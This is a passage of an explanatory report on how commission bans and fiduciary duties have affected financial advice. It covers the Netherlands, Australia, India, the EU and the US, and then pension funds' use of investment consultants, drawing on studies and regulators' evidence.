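The Netherlands, Australia and India all restricted commissions between 2009 and 2014. The Dutch evaluation is the most useful on whether people pay for candid advice, because it includes advisers' answers on whether clients pay when the advice is to buy nothing. Australia changed so many rules at once that the ban's effect is hard to isolate. India banned only the charge that paid for most commissions, and fund companies found other ways to pay commissions.

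### The Netherlands

In January 2013, the Netherlands banned commissions on mortgages, life insurance, funeral insurance, individual disability insurance and other complex products. Clients had to pay advisers directly, and banks and insurers that advised on their own products had to charge separately for the advice. Trail commissions on older contracts and commissions on general insurance continued.

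A similar ban for investment firms followed in January 2014. For one more year, firms could accept commissions on open-ended funds if they passed the whole amount on to the client, according to Mondaq's *Commission Ban for Investment Firms*.

The official Dutch evaluation covers only the 2013 ban, so it is mainly about mortgages and insurance. Risseeuw, Hoefsloot and colleagues (2017) wrote the half on advisers and providers, *Zakelijker verhoudingen*, after interviewing people across the industry and surveying 333 advisers. Independent advisers charged more on average than banks and insurers, but they kept their market share for almost every product.

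*Consumenten en financieel advies* (Elsen, van Giesen et al., 2017), the consumer half of the evaluation, found that only 28% of people knew that clients pay advisers directly, although other surveys found that about 80% knew. Of those thinking of buying a product, 37% expected free advice. More than a third of clients haggled over the adviser's fee.

Clients were especially reluctant to pay for advice that didn't lead to a purchase. Before the ban, industry participants told the AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, that consumers do not regard advice as a service unless a product comes with it. Advisers' answers in 2017 partly support this. 20% said they were never paid when they advised a client not to buy, 35% said they were only sometimes paid, 30% usually and 15% always.

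Advisers were partly responsible for this. Many used the free first meeting to check whether a product suited the client, and so avoided having to bill anyone for advice not to buy. Their income therefore still depended largely on sales, although the law allowed them to charge whether or not the client bought. Advice not to buy was also fairly rare, except for disability insurance, where more than 40% of advisers gave it regularly. For other products, no more than 10% to 15% did.

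Two-thirds of advisers had sold advice without arranging a product, but only 1% to 2% of clients bought advice this way. After a sale, advisers also offered help by the hour, for a fixed sum or by subscription, and about 18% of clients had a subscription. Clients were reluctant to subscribe because they didn't know whether they would ever need the help.

Unprompted advice was even harder to charge for. An adviser has to collect information about an existing client to find out whether the client should change products, but can bill for this work only if the client has asked for it. Once the work is done, the client has little reason to ask. Most advisers still gave unprompted advice about products they had arranged themselves, but only a quarter regularly did so about other products.

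Direct payment also made advisers less willing to raise subjects the client hadn't asked about. One provider said that the share of new mortgages sold with payment protection insurance fell from about half before the ban to less than 10% afterwards. Some of the lost sales may have been policies that people bought only because advisers earned a commission, while others may have been useful cover that advisers no longer mentioned. Mortgage arrears had not worsened by 2017, but it was too early to judge the effect.

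More people bought products without advice, and three-quarters of advisers reported growing demand for this option. In one survey, about 1% of term life insurance buyers went without advice in 2013. A later estimate by Elsen and colleagues was just over 30%, but the two surveys may not be comparable, and online sales were already growing before the ban. The share of people who took out mortgages without advice was still only about 4%.

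Some people who went without advice needed it more than others who sought it. Lenders and advisers said that first-time buyers often had simple finances but sought advice because they felt inexperienced. People moving to their second or third home often had more complicated finances but thought they knew enough. The law required customers to take a test of knowledge and experience before buying most of these products without advice, but the result wasn't binding, and some providers let customers retake the test until they passed.

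An experiment by Elsen and colleagues suggests that visible prices could discourage people who know the least about finance from using an adviser. In *Wet- en regelgeving financiële markten* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2018), the finance minister told parliament that participants who saw a clear overview of the available services and their prices shifted towards cheaper ones. Those who answered none of four finance questions correctly were the most likely to give up the adviser. The most knowledgeable participants had the strongest preference for an independent adviser.

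Price mattered less in real purchases. Only 2% of recent buyers said they had gone without advice because of the cost. Most people didn't compare prices, and many who had planned to buy without advice changed their minds after realising how little they knew or talking to an adviser. The minister concluded that advisers could explain their value once they met the client. This means a client's willingness to pay depends partly on how persuasive the adviser is, which may have little to do with candour.

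More than half of independent advisers thought their own advice had improved since 2011 or 2012, but 69% thought the products they recommended suited clients about as well as before. Advisers had mainly become better at following the legally required steps, which the industry credited mostly to new exams, closer supervision and better software. The disappearance of products designed around high commissions is more clearly due to the ban.

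The ban did not obviously drive advisers out of business. The number of licensed firms fell by 4.7% in 2011 and 3.7% in 2012, before the ban, and between 2.2% and 3.2% a year over the next four years. The comparison is imperfect because Dutch advisers had been adjusting for years before the ban. From 2008, the government gradually reduced the share of commission they could take up front from 80% to 50%, according to COVER's *Banning protection commissions*.

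The minister judged the ban effective but thought it almost impossible to separate its effects from those of the other reforms. Risseeuw and colleagues also had no measurements from before the ban and relied mostly on what advisers and providers told them. Their findings on what clients were willing to pay therefore partly reflect what advisers dared to charge.

There is less evidence on the investment ban. BVI (2023), the German fund industry's trade body, estimates that after the Dutch and British bans, households' quarterly returns rose by only 0.04%, which could easily be due to chance. It also estimates that households put €84 less per person into funds each quarter. BVI represents companies that sell through commission-paid advisers. Because the study covers only two bans, it is also hard to rule out that other changes in those countries explain the results.

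Commissions remained for general insurance, and buyers had a right to ask what the adviser would earn. They hardly ever did, according to a later letter to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen.

### Australia

Australia's Future of Financial Advice reforms became compulsory in July 2013. They banned commissions on new investment and pension products, but exempted life insurance and allowed commissions on existing investments to continue. The reforms also required advisers to act in the client's best interests. Advisers who charged an ongoing fee had to ask clients every two years whether they wanted to continue.

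In 2019, an Australian Royal Commission into misconduct in the financial industry recommended ending the remaining investment commissions, and a new law did so from January 2021. Life insurance commissions are still allowed, but since 2020 the upfront payment has been capped at 60% of the first year's premium.

The median yearly fee for advice rose from about A$2,500 in 2018 to just under A$4,000 in 2023, according to the research firm Adviser Ratings. Inflation explains part of the increase. Many firms also dropped their smaller clients, which raises the median even if the remaining clients' fees stay the same.

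Making fees visible did not ensure that clients received the service they paid for. Australia's Royal Commission heard that large firms had charged many customers for ongoing advice the firms never provided. By the end of 2022, six of the largest institutions had paid more than A$4 billion in compensation for these charges and for poor advice.

In a 2019 survey by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), only 12% of respondents had taken financial advice in the previous year. The number of advisers in Australia fell from about 28,000 at the end of 2018 to about 16,000 in 2023.

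Australia's 2013 ban is unlikely to have directly caused the fall in adviser numbers, because they kept growing for five years after it. From January 2019, new advisers needed a relevant degree and a year of supervised work, and existing ones had to pass an exam. The big banks were also selling or closing most of their advice businesses after a series of expensive and embarrassing scandals. The end of the older commissions probably pushed out some advisers who depended on them. The 2018 peak is also a misleading starting point for measuring the fall, because some people registered that year to avoid the new entry rules.

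ASIC's reviews suggest that commissions harm advice, but that banning them isn't enough. In 2014, ASIC examined 202 pieces of advice on life insurance, which the ban did not cover. Advice from advisers on high upfront commissions failed to meet legal standards in 45% of cases, compared with 7% for advisers paid in other ways. The gap is large, though the advisers were not a random sample, and those who chose high commissions may have differed in other respects.

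In 2018, ASIC reviewed advice from Australia's five largest banking and financial groups on switching to their own pension products. In 75% of the files, advisers had not shown that they were acting in the client's best interests. These advisers worked under the commission ban, but their employers still profited when clients bought the group's products. As in the Netherlands, nobody had comparable measurements from before the ban, so we can't tell whether advice had improved.

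The government then turned to the shortage of advice. The Quality of Advice Review, led by the lawyer Michelle Levy and published in 2023, recommended simplifying the rules and having banks and pension funds give more basic advice. It did not recommend bringing back investment commissions. A 2024 law simplified the paperwork for ongoing fees and required advisers to get a client's consent before taking an insurance commission.

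In March 2025, the Australian government published draft legislation that would shorten advice documents and let pension funds prompt their members with suggestions. It also planned a new class of adviser, with less training, to give simple advice. These changes would make basic advice easier to provide, much as Britain has done with targeted support. At the same time, Australia was raising the standard for full advice. Most existing advisers had until January 2026 to meet the new education standard, though experienced advisers with clean records were exempt.

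### India

In August 2009, India's securities regulator, SEBI, stopped mutual funds from charging entry loads, which were sales charges deducted from each new investment. Before then, an investor who put in ₹100,000 typically paid ₹2,250, most of which went to the broker. SEBI wanted investors to pay brokers directly instead, according to Morningstar's *SEBI Bans Entry Load on Mutual Funds* (2009).

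It did not ban the commissions themselves. Fund companies could still pay brokers out of yearly management fees, money left over from earlier entry loads, or exit loads, which investors pay when they sell. Anagol, Marisetty and colleagues (2017), in *On the Impact of Regulating Commissions*, studied what happened next. (Anagol also co-wrote the audit of Indian insurance agents.)

The total cost of investing in funds that had charged high entry loads fell by about 1.4 percentage points compared with other funds, whether the investor held the investment for six months or six years. Exit loads rose slightly, but not nearly enough to offset the lost entry load. The cost estimate covers only the minority of funds for which complete fee information was available.

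Brokers still earned substantial commissions after the ban. By one estimate, the average upfront commission fell from 1.78% of the investment in 2008 to 0.94% in early 2010. On a small group of funds from one large company, brokers could earn a two-year total of about 3.2% before the ban and slightly more after it, because higher trail commissions made up for lower upfront ones. These were probably among the better-paying funds, since the data included only funds with a recent sale or a change in commission.

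The number of retail accounts fell by about 9% after the ban, and newspapers often blamed the ban for the industry's troubles. To test this, Anagol and colleagues compared 588 funds that had charged entry loads of at least 2.25% with 237 that had charged less. The first group should have lost more business if brokers had been bringing in customers mainly for the entry load, but its monthly inflows rose by about 0.7% of assets relative to the second group. This difference could be due to chance, though the estimates rule out a large relative fall.

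This is the best attempt in any of the three countries to isolate the effect of a ban, but it could miss an important part of that effect. If some brokers stopped selling funds altogether, both groups would have lost customers, and comparing them would not show this loss. Anagol and colleagues think the ban was probably not the main cause of the decline, because households were also putting less money into bank deposits, shares and bonds, and more into gold and property.

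SEBI had hoped to stop brokers from moving clients in and out of funds to earn new commissions. Ray (2013), in *Entry Load Ban and its Impact in India*, reports that investors did begin to hold funds for longer. That is encouraging, but other market changes could also explain it, and the study did not measure the quality of advice.

SEBI restricted commissions again in 2018, banning most upfront payments but still allowing brokers to earn trail commissions. IIMU Business Review warns that removing distributors' incentives entirely could harm people who, without distributors, would invest too cautiously or not at all.

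### Direct funds and fee-only advisers in India

Since January 2013, Indian fund companies have had to offer a "direct" version of each fund alongside the regular one. Both versions hold the same investments, but the direct one has lower yearly costs because it pays no commission to a distributor. On a stock fund, the saving is often 0.5 to 1 percentage point a year. Investors can keep the saving or use it to pay an adviser.

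At first, few individuals bought direct funds. Anagol and colleagues report that brokers still brought in 91% of new money for equity funds in 2015. By the mid-2020s, direct funds held nearly half of all mutual fund assets, but companies and other institutions owned much of that money. Individuals held roughly a quarter of their mutual fund assets in direct funds.

Even investors who chose direct funds mostly did not spend the savings on advice. Many bought through apps that make few or no recommendations. India had only about 1,000 registered investment advisers in the mid-2020s, while Anagol and colleagues had counted about 92,000 mutual fund brokers a decade earlier.

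The price of advice explains part of this. Suppose an adviser charges ₹15,000 a year and direct funds save the client 0.75% of the amount invested each year. The saving covers the fee only if the client has at least ₹2 million invested, and most Indian investors have far less. A client with ₹200,000 invested would pay only ₹1,500 a year through a 0.75% commission, and would not be billed for it separately.

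The supply of fee-only advisers was also limited. SEBI required advisers to have particular qualifications, pass exams and keep detailed records, and it capped their fees. It relaxed some of these rules in late 2024, partly because so few people had registered. Indian investors' choice between direct and regular funds is therefore a good test of whether they will leave a commission-paid distributor to save money, but a weaker test of whether they want to pay for candid advice, because many would have struggled to find a fee-only adviser.

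### The European Union's abandoned ban

In early 2023, the European Commission was considering banning commissions throughout the EU. Mairead McGuinness, then financial services commissioner, argued that investors paid an average of 35% more for products sold on commission, according to cep's *Ban on Commission in Financial Services Markets*. But part of that difference pays for advice.

In May 2023, after opposition from the industry and several governments, including Germany's, the European Commission proposed banning commissions only on sales without advice, where they are hardest to justify as payment for a service. The European Parliament and the member states both dropped the ban from their versions of the law in 2024.

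| | Netherlands | Australia | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was banned | Commissions on complex products (2013) and investments (2014) | New investment commissions (2013), then the remaining ones (2021) | Entry loads (2009), then most upfront commissions (2018) |
| What clients paid | A direct fee, often not charged when the advice was "don't buy" | Median yearly fee up from about A$2,500 to A$4,000 between 2018 and 2023 | About 1.4 points less in funds with high entry loads |
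| Use of advice | More purchases without advice, but few buyers gave cost as the reason | Adviser numbers down by over 40% from 2018 to 2023 | No relative fall in sales of the most affected funds |
| Quality of advice | Better by advisers' own account, with several causes | Serious failures continued after the ban | Not measured |
| How well the ban's effect can be isolated | Poorly | Poorly, because of education rules and bank exits | Fairly well for fund sales, poorly for advice |

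## Fiduciary duty and the move to fees in the United States

American regulators have never generally banned investment commissions, but they have argued about what advisers who earn them owe their clients. According to Proskauer's *What's Old Is New Again*, the Labor Department repeatedly tried over more than 15 years to put more brokers under a fiduciary duty, and each time a court struck down the change or the department withdrew it. Most advisers moved from commissions to asset-based fees anyway.

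### Two regimes and a third

Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that a fiduciary must meet a standard "stricter than the morals of the market place". Registered investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, while brokers owe a less strict one.

In practice, the standards for brokers and investment advisers overlap. According to the sample client notices in *Disclosure of Investment Advisor and Broker-Dealer Relationships* (2022), neither has to choose the cheapest, least risky or best-performing product. Brokers must disclose conflicts of interest and sometimes reduce them. Investment advisers must disclose conflicts and get the client's consent, which can be indirect. A fiduciary can therefore keep a profitable conflict if the client has agreed to it, perhaps by signing a form without reading it closely.

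The Labor Department enforces a separate law, ERISA, which covers workplace retirement plans. An adviser who counts as a fiduciary under ERISA generally cannot accept a commission for a recommendation without a special exemption, so the definition matters a lot to brokers. Since 1975, the department has used a five-part test, listed in Principal's *Retirement plans compliance news March 2026* (2026). To count as a fiduciary, an adviser must give investment advice for a fee, give it regularly, have a mutual understanding with the client, tailor the advice to the client's needs, and provide the main basis for the decision.

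Many disputes concern the word "regularly". When people retire or change jobs, they often move their savings from a workplace plan to an individual account. This move, called a rollover, may be the largest financial decision they ever make, but they might take advice on it only once. A broker who gives that advice and never speaks to the client again fails the test and is not a fiduciary under ERISA.

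| Year | What changed | A broker's one-off rollover advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The Labor Department widened its definition of a fiduciary | Generally fiduciary once the rule began to apply in 2017 |
| 2018 | A federal appeals court struck the rule down | Usually not fiduciary |
| 2020 | The SEC's "best interest" rule took effect, and the Labor Department reinterpreted "regularly" | Subject to the SEC's rule, and fiduciary if it began a lasting relationship |
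| 2024 | The Labor Department issued another wide definition, which two Texas courts suspended | No change |
| 2026 | The same courts struck down the 2024 rule, and the department restored the 1975 test | Subject to the SEC's rule, but usually not fiduciary |

Courts also rejected the 2020 reinterpretation, and the department withdrew it in March 2026 (Groom Law Group, 2026, *DOL Rolls Back 2024 Fiduciary Rule and 2020 Interpretation of Five-Part Test*). By then, the department had stopped defending the 2024 rule. It said it had no plans for a replacement (US Department of Labor, 2026). Its latest fiduciary proposal, from November 2026, concerns environmental and social funds in workplace plans (Almazora, 2026, *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries*).

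### Annuity sales after the 2016 rule

Although the 2016 rule lasted less than two years, it let researchers see how brokers react to a stricter duty. In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied sales of variable annuities. These are insurance contracts whose value depends on the investments inside them, often with a guarantee, such as a minimum income for life. They can be expensive and hard to compare, and insurers typically pay brokers more for selling the expensive ones.

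Egan and colleagues estimated that annuity sales responded four times as strongly to what brokers earned as to what investors paid. After the department proposed its rule, sales of high-expense annuities fell by 52%. Sales became more responsive to expenses, and insurers made relatively more low-expense annuities available.

That is a large effect for a rule that had barely taken effect. But a before-and-after comparison of sales can also pick up other changes in the market, and it does not show what the lost customers did instead. Some may have bought a cheaper annuity or kept their money where it was. Others may have bought a different product that paid the broker well, as happened in India when insurance agents had to disclose commissions on only some policies.

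### Better advice or fewer firms?

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing states instead of dates. (Vivek Bhattacharya did not work on the German and Hong Kong studies described earlier.) Judges in some states have held that brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, while judges in other states have not. The paper uses records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying an income at a later date, to compare sales under the two kinds of state law.

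Where brokers owed the duty, the annuities they sold earned 0.25 percentage points a year more after adjusting for risk. On $100,000 that otherwise grows by 5% a year, this is worth about $3,900 after ten years. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

The second result makes the first harder to interpret. A fiduciary duty brings legal and compliance costs regardless of how good a firm's advice is, and these may drive some firms out of the market. Suppose five firms sell annuities that return 4% and five sell annuities that return 3%, so the average is 3.5%. If two of the worse firms leave, the average rises to 3.63% even though no firm's advice has improved. But bad advice may be more profitable, in which case the better firms might leave first. If two of them do, the average falls to 3.38%.

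A duty can also make bad advice more expensive for the adviser, because a client who receives it is more likely to sue and win. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, this raises w, the adviser's cost of a bad match. If the commission is $3,500 and w doubles from $5,000 to $10,000, the adviser recommends the product only if it has at least a 32.5% chance of suiting the client, up from 15%.

Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate these effects and found that both mattered, so some of the improvement came from firms having less reason to give bad advice. In their simulations, tightening the duty further continued to improve advice, which counts against the fear that a strict law would mainly drive out good firms. These results depend on the model's accuracy, however, and advice could improve on average while fewer people receive it.

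Both studies compare a fiduciary duty with the suitability standard that brokers faced before 2020. The SEC's newer rule is stricter, so extending a full fiduciary duty to brokers today would probably bring a smaller gain than the studies found. The studies are good evidence that a fiduciary duty can reduce the harm from conflicts of interest. However, they measure what brokers sold rather than what they told clients, so they do not test whether the duty makes an adviser more willing to contradict a client.

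### Why advisers moved to fees

The shift away from commissions was well under way before 2016, so the Labor Department's rule did not start it. Demand for less conflicted advice could explain part of it, since some clients presumably looked for an adviser who had no reason to prefer one fund to another. At the German bank that offered a choice of payment, clients who switched to an asset-based fee followed much more of the same advice, so the fee itself may make an adviser seem more trustworthy.

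But advisers had their own good reasons to switch. An adviser who looks after $50 million at 0.96% can expect about $480,000 a year without selling anything new. A broker with the same clients and a trail commission of 0.25% can count on $125,000 and has to earn the rest through sales. If clients' portfolios grow by 6% a year, the adviser's income doubles in about twelve years without new clients or a higher fee rate. Fee income falls when markets do, but it is much steadier than income from new sales.

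The law also encouraged the move to fees. In 2007, a federal appeals court struck down an SEC exemption that had let brokers charge asset-based fees without registering as investment advisers. After the Department of Labor issued its fiduciary rule in 2016, Merrill Lynch announced that it would stop offering new commission-based retirement accounts. Clients of such firms could end up paying a fee without having asked for one.

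Many clients also don't seem to know what they pay. According to Financial Advisor, an older survey by the research firm Cerulli found that most investors in their sixties and seventies either weren't sure what their fees were or wrongly believed that advice was free. Clients who don't know their fees can still prefer an adviser they think is on their side, but they can't be weighing carefully what they pay for candour.

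If demand for candid advice had been the main cause of the move to fees, hourly fees should have spread too, because they give the adviser even less reason to favour one answer over another. Hourly fees remain rare, while the arrangement that gives advisers a steady, growing income has taken over most of the market. This suggests that advisers' interests mattered more than clients' demand for candour, although clients may well have gained from the change.

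### Advice that shrinks the fee

An asset-based fee still rewards the adviser for keeping money in the account. Suppose a client has $150,000 in bonds that yield 4.5% and a mortgage of the same size that costs 6.5%. After a fee of 0.96%, the bonds earn 3.54%. Selling them to pay off the mortgage would make the client about $4,440 a year better off, before tax, and would cost the adviser $1,440 a year in fees. There can be good reasons to keep the bonds, such as needing money for emergencies, so an adviser can easily defend not recommending the sale.

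Annuities give the two kinds of adviser opposite incentives. A retiree who worries about outliving their savings might use $200,000 to buy a simple annuity that pays an income for life. An adviser on an asset-based fee would usually lose $1,920 a year, whereas an insurance agent would earn a commission. The retiree may therefore hear too little about annuities from the fee-based adviser and too much from the agent. Knowing this could help clients recognise candid advice, because a recommendation to buy the annuity is more believable from the adviser who would lose money by it.

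The conflict probably costs clients the most when they should stay in a former employer's plan. If $100,000 grows by 6% a year for twenty years, it becomes about $320,700, but only about $264,400 if the client moves it to an adviser who buys the same investments and charges 0.96% a year. The adviser may make up for some of that $56,000 difference through tax planning or by preventing a panic sale, but has a reason to overestimate how much.

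Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty in all of these cases, so they cannot simply ignore the client's best interests. But a client who never hears about the annuity or about staying in the plan is unlikely to complain.

### The small market for hourly and flat fees

Hourly fees avoid these conflicts, but they are less common than even the low figures in Envestnet's survey suggest, because an adviser who bills a few clients by the hour may earn most of their income in other ways. In Kitces's survey, 92% of advisers used asset-based fees in some way, so at most 8% relied entirely on hourly fees, flat fees or commissions.

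An hourly business is hard to run. At $300 an hour, an adviser would have to bill 1,600 hours to match the $480,000 in the earlier example. If each client buys two hours, that means 800 clients a year, and the adviser has to keep persuading clients to return or finding new ones. The adviser who manages $50 million might have only a hundred clients, who pay automatically until they leave.

A flat yearly fee gives the adviser a steady income and removes the financial reason to argue against paying off a mortgage or buying an annuity. But the adviser still loses the client's whole fee by telling them that they no longer need help, and has to ask openly for every increase. A client with simple finances may also pay more than under an asset-based fee, since $3,000 a year is 3% of a $100,000 portfolio.

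### Small savers and conflicted advice

The strongest argument against a stricter duty is that people with little money may lose access to advice. An adviser charging 0.96% a year would earn $192 from a saver with $20,000, which covers about 38 minutes at $300 an hour. Two hours at that rate would cost the saver $600, or 3% of their savings. A 5.75% commission is also expensive, at $1,150, but it covers the broker's advice, and the saver owes it only if they buy. If a stricter duty makes that sale too risky for the broker, the saver may get no advice and leave the money in cash for decades, which could be worse than buying a mediocre fund.

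In the announcement of the 2026 change, Daniel Aronowitz, the Labor Department official responsible for retirement plans, argues instead that the 2024 rule wrongly treated brokers and insurance agents as fiduciaries when they had no "relationship of trust and confidence" with the client. The SEC and the states already regulate them, and InvestmentNews' *Texas court tosses Biden-era DOL fiduciary rule, handing win to industry groups* (2026) reports that the SEC's and states' best-interest standards remain in force.

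Supporters of a stricter duty reply that clients trust brokers, partly because many brokers call themselves financial advisers. Clients who think the advice is free cannot allow for how the broker is paid. A rollover may also involve a lifetime's savings, so it seems odd to exempt the advice from the strictest duty because the client needed it only once. The 2024 rule would have closed that gap, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOL Restores Prior 401(k) Test After Biden Rule Axed* (2026) explains. On this view, access to advice is a poor argument for commissions if the advice leads small savers to buy products that make them worse off.

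The annuity studies support this side on the quality of advice. The evidence on access is weaker, because a 16% fall in firm entry does not measure how many savers went without help. The remaining firms may have taken on the same clients or kept only the richer ones. Annuity buyers also tend to have substantial savings, so even a direct count of them would be weak evidence about people with $20,000.

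Facciolo (2015) thinks the debate should have focused on the particular practices that create conflicts instead of the fiduciary label. A narrower rule might, for example, require insurers to pay brokers the same commission on cheap and expensive annuities. Small savers could still pay through a commission. Brokers would have less reason to recommend the expensive annuity, but they would still earn nothing by telling a client to buy neither.

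## Institutional buyers: investment consultants and unbundled research

Pension funds find it hard to tell whether their advisers are any good, and European fund managers bought less research once they had to pay for it separately. Pension funds and university endowments should have less trouble getting good advice than small savers, who may end up with poor advice because they know little about finance and can't afford anything better. These institutions invest millions or billions, many employ professional staff, and they pay for advice directly. Fund managers, who buy research on the companies they invest in, should be better buyers still.

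### What an investment consultant does

An investment consultant advises the people in charge of a large pool of money, such as the trustees of a pension fund. In *Picking winners?*, Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez (2013) describe the usual process. The consultant first helps the trustees set objectives, divide the money among shares, bonds and other assets, and decide between active and passive funds. If they choose active funds, the consultant draws up a shortlist of managers. The consultant then monitors the managers the trustees hire and may recommend replacing them.

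British pension trustees must by law obtain and consider written advice when they invest, so part of the demand for this advice is compulsory. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the British market and commissioned a survey of 966 trustees. The CMA's *The market for Investment Consultancy services and Fiduciary Management services* (2018) reports that 94% of pension schemes with at least 1,000 members bought consultancy, compared with about half of those with fewer than 100.

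Clients usually pay consultants a retainer for regular work and a separate charge for occasional work, such as finding a new manager. Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Virtual Reality?*, estimate that consultants' fees average 0.09% of assets a year for clients with less than $70 million and 0.02% for those with around $1 billion. At those rates, a fund with $50 million would pay about $45,000 a year, and one with $1 billion about $200,000.

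This is close to fee-only advice, but candour can still cost the consultant money. A consultant who recommends keeping the present manager cannot charge for a search, and one who recommends index funds throughout has less to search for and monitor. Some consultants also offer fiduciary management, in which they make the investment decisions themselves, typically for a percentage of the assets. They give up this larger fee if they advise trustees to keep making their own decisions.

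### Which funds consultants recommend

Jenkinson and colleagues used yearly surveys in which consultants named the American share funds they recommended. The surveys ran from 1999 to 2011, and an average of 29 consultants answered each year. By 2011, those surveyed had about 90% of the world consulting market. The consultants also rated fund managers on several qualities, so the researchers could estimate which factors influenced the recommendations.

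| If a fund moved from the bottom to the top of the rankings for | Extra recommendations a year |
|---|---|
| Returns over the past two years | about 0.5 |
| Service, such as useful reports and capable client staff | about 1.2 |
| "Soft" investment factors: clear decisions, a capable portfolio manager and a consistent philosophy | just over 6 |

Consultants therefore did not simply chase returns, which is encouraging because an adviser who looks past a lucky year may be able to tell clients something they could not learn from a performance chart. But the same consultants supplied both the ratings and the recommendations. A consultant who already likes a manager may rate that manager highly on everything, so the table may overstate how much the soft factors influenced the recommendations.

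Clients followed the advice. When a fund gained recommendations from a third of the consultants, it grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year. A fund that lost that many recommendations shrank by about as much.

The recommended funds did not do better afterwards. Counting each recommendation equally, they returned 7.13% a year before management fees, one percentage point less than funds that no consultant recommended. When the researchers gave larger funds more weight, the two groups' results were too close to tell apart. The reason seems to be size. Recommended funds managed $4 billion on average, against $0.8 billion for the others, and larger funds tended to earn less. Consultants may have had little choice about this, because a client with a great deal to invest may need a large fund. Even after allowing for size, however, Jenkinson and colleagues found no sign that the recommendations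 added value. The published version reaches the same conclusion, according to a summary by Sanders (2017), in *Picking Winners?*

Skill is hard to find in American shares, and consultants might do better in other markets. The analysis in the appendices to the CMA's *Investment Consultants Market Investigation* (2018) covers more kinds of investment. Funds that eight consultants rated as a "buy" between 2006 and 2015 beat their benchmarks by 0.23 percentage points a quarter before fees, but the average fund in the data, whatever its rating, also beat its benchmark, by 0.17 points. After fees, the advantage of the "buy" funds fell to 0.04 points, which could easily be due to chance. When the CMA drew up "buy" lists at random, 39% of them did better after fees than the real ones.

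The consultants objected that shares made up almost 70% of the "buy" funds in this analysis, compared with about 45% of pension schemes' actual investments, and that clients care about risk as well as return. The CMA accepted that its figures did not show whether consultants as a group add value by recommending funds, though it found some evidence that certain consultants do.

Consultants can also help by negotiating lower fund fees. The CMA put the average discount on fund managers' list fees at 13%. If a client's active funds would otherwise charge 0.50%, the discount saves 0.065% a year. On $1 billion, that is $650,000, more than three times the consultant's average fee for a client of that size. On $50 million, it is $32,500, which covers most of the $45,000 fee. A large client might have obtained the discount alone, and index funds would probably have saved more, but trustees can see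 this saving on a bill.

### Claims that clients cannot check

Trustees who want to compare consultants' past recommendations have little to go on except the consultants' own claims. Cookson and colleagues could check those claims because Britain's FCA had collected the full records of three consultants with a combined share of about 60% of the British market. On average, the consultants claimed that their recommended funds had beaten benchmarks by 1.73% a year before fees. The researchers found that the same funds earned 0.20% a year less than similar funds that clients could have bought instead.

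Consultants could produce this gap without inventing figures. Part of it came from comparing funds with benchmarks, which the average institutional fund beat before fees. Some consultants also included "backfilled" returns, which fund managers add to a database later and are more likely to add when the returns are good. Some left out certain funds for no clear reason.

Another practice was to count only funds that had stayed on the recommended list for some time. Suppose a consultant recommends ten funds, of which five beat the benchmark by two percentage points and five trail it by two. Their average advantage is zero. If the consultant drops three of the trailing funds during the first year and leaves them out of the record, five of the remaining seven, or 71%, have beaten the benchmark, and the average advantage is almost 0.9 points.

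One of the three consultants claimed that 88% of its recommended funds had beaten their benchmarks over five years, and another claimed 76%. Cookson and colleagues found that only about 52% of recommended funds beat the median fund of their type, and even that figure excludes funds that did not survive for five years. The funds that consultants told clients to leave beat their benchmarks by as much as the recommended funds did.

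Discounting every consultant's claims would not be enough to identify the better consultants, because those with better claims did not reliably have better records. Retail clients who can't assess advice can at least ask how the adviser earns money, but institutional clients already pay their consultants directly and still can't tell which consultant is better.

### Hiring after good years

Pension funds also make their own mistakes. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) examines how 3,400 pension funds and similar investors hired and dismissed fund managers between 1994 and 2003. These investors hired managers who had recently done very well, but the good results then stopped. LeCompte, summarising an earlier version of the paper with 8,204 hirings, reports that managers of American shares beat the market by 12.0% before they were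 hired and by only 0.7% afterwards.

This is return chasing by professionals, although they were choosing managers rather than a fashionable industry. Jenkinson and colleagues found that consultants gave past returns little weight, and that money flowed towards funds with good recent returns even after allowing for changes in consultants' recommendations. Some of the chasing may therefore come from the clients.

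Dismissing managers did not help either. Investors dismissed managers for poor returns and for other reasons, and afterward those managers did about as well as the market, or sometimes better. In the cases where Goyal and Wahal could match a dismissal with the hiring that followed, the client would have earned about the same by keeping the old manager.

Changing managers is expensive, so a scheme is worse off if its new manager does only as well as the old one. Here, too, the candid advice would often have been not to switch. The CMA obtained estimates from the fund company BlackRock that selling British shares costs 0.05% to 0.10% of their value and buying them costs 0.55% to 0.60%. At those rates, a scheme that replaced a £100 million portfolio of British shares with an entirely different one would pay £600,000 to £700,000.

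Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2024) found in *Choosing Investment Managers* that clients were also more likely to hire a fund manager they already had a personal connection to. The connection mattered about as much as past returns, and it did not lead to better results. In a 2020 draft covering $1.6 trillion of hirings, Goyal and colleagues also counted connections to the client's consultant, and reported that the chosen firms later did worse than those passed over. If connections gave clients private knowledge of a manager's ability, the returns should have been better.

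### Why trustees keep paying

There are at least four reasons why pension funds might go on buying recommendations that don't raise returns.

Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that consultants may act as "money doctors", who give trustees the confidence to choose a manager at all. This is plausible because many trustees are not investment specialists. In the CMA's survey, 76% of schemes with a consultant called the service "very important", and trustees were generally satisfied. But as with retail clients, satisfaction is a poor guide to quality when the client can't observe it.

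Consultants may also protect trustees from blame, since a trustee who hires a manager on a leading consultant's advice has a defence if the manager fails. Jenkinson and colleagues cite evidence that the investors most sensitive to bad headlines are the most likely to use consultants, and that pension funds follow consultants' recommendations over their own forecasts. Cookson and colleagues found that recommended funds stayed closer to their benchmarks than other funds but were no less volatile. Staying close to the benchmark makes an embarrassing result less likely, but it is of little use to a pensioner, who lives on the total return. None of this proves that trustees are mainly protecting themselves, since someone who knows little about fund managers might sensibly defer to a specialist.

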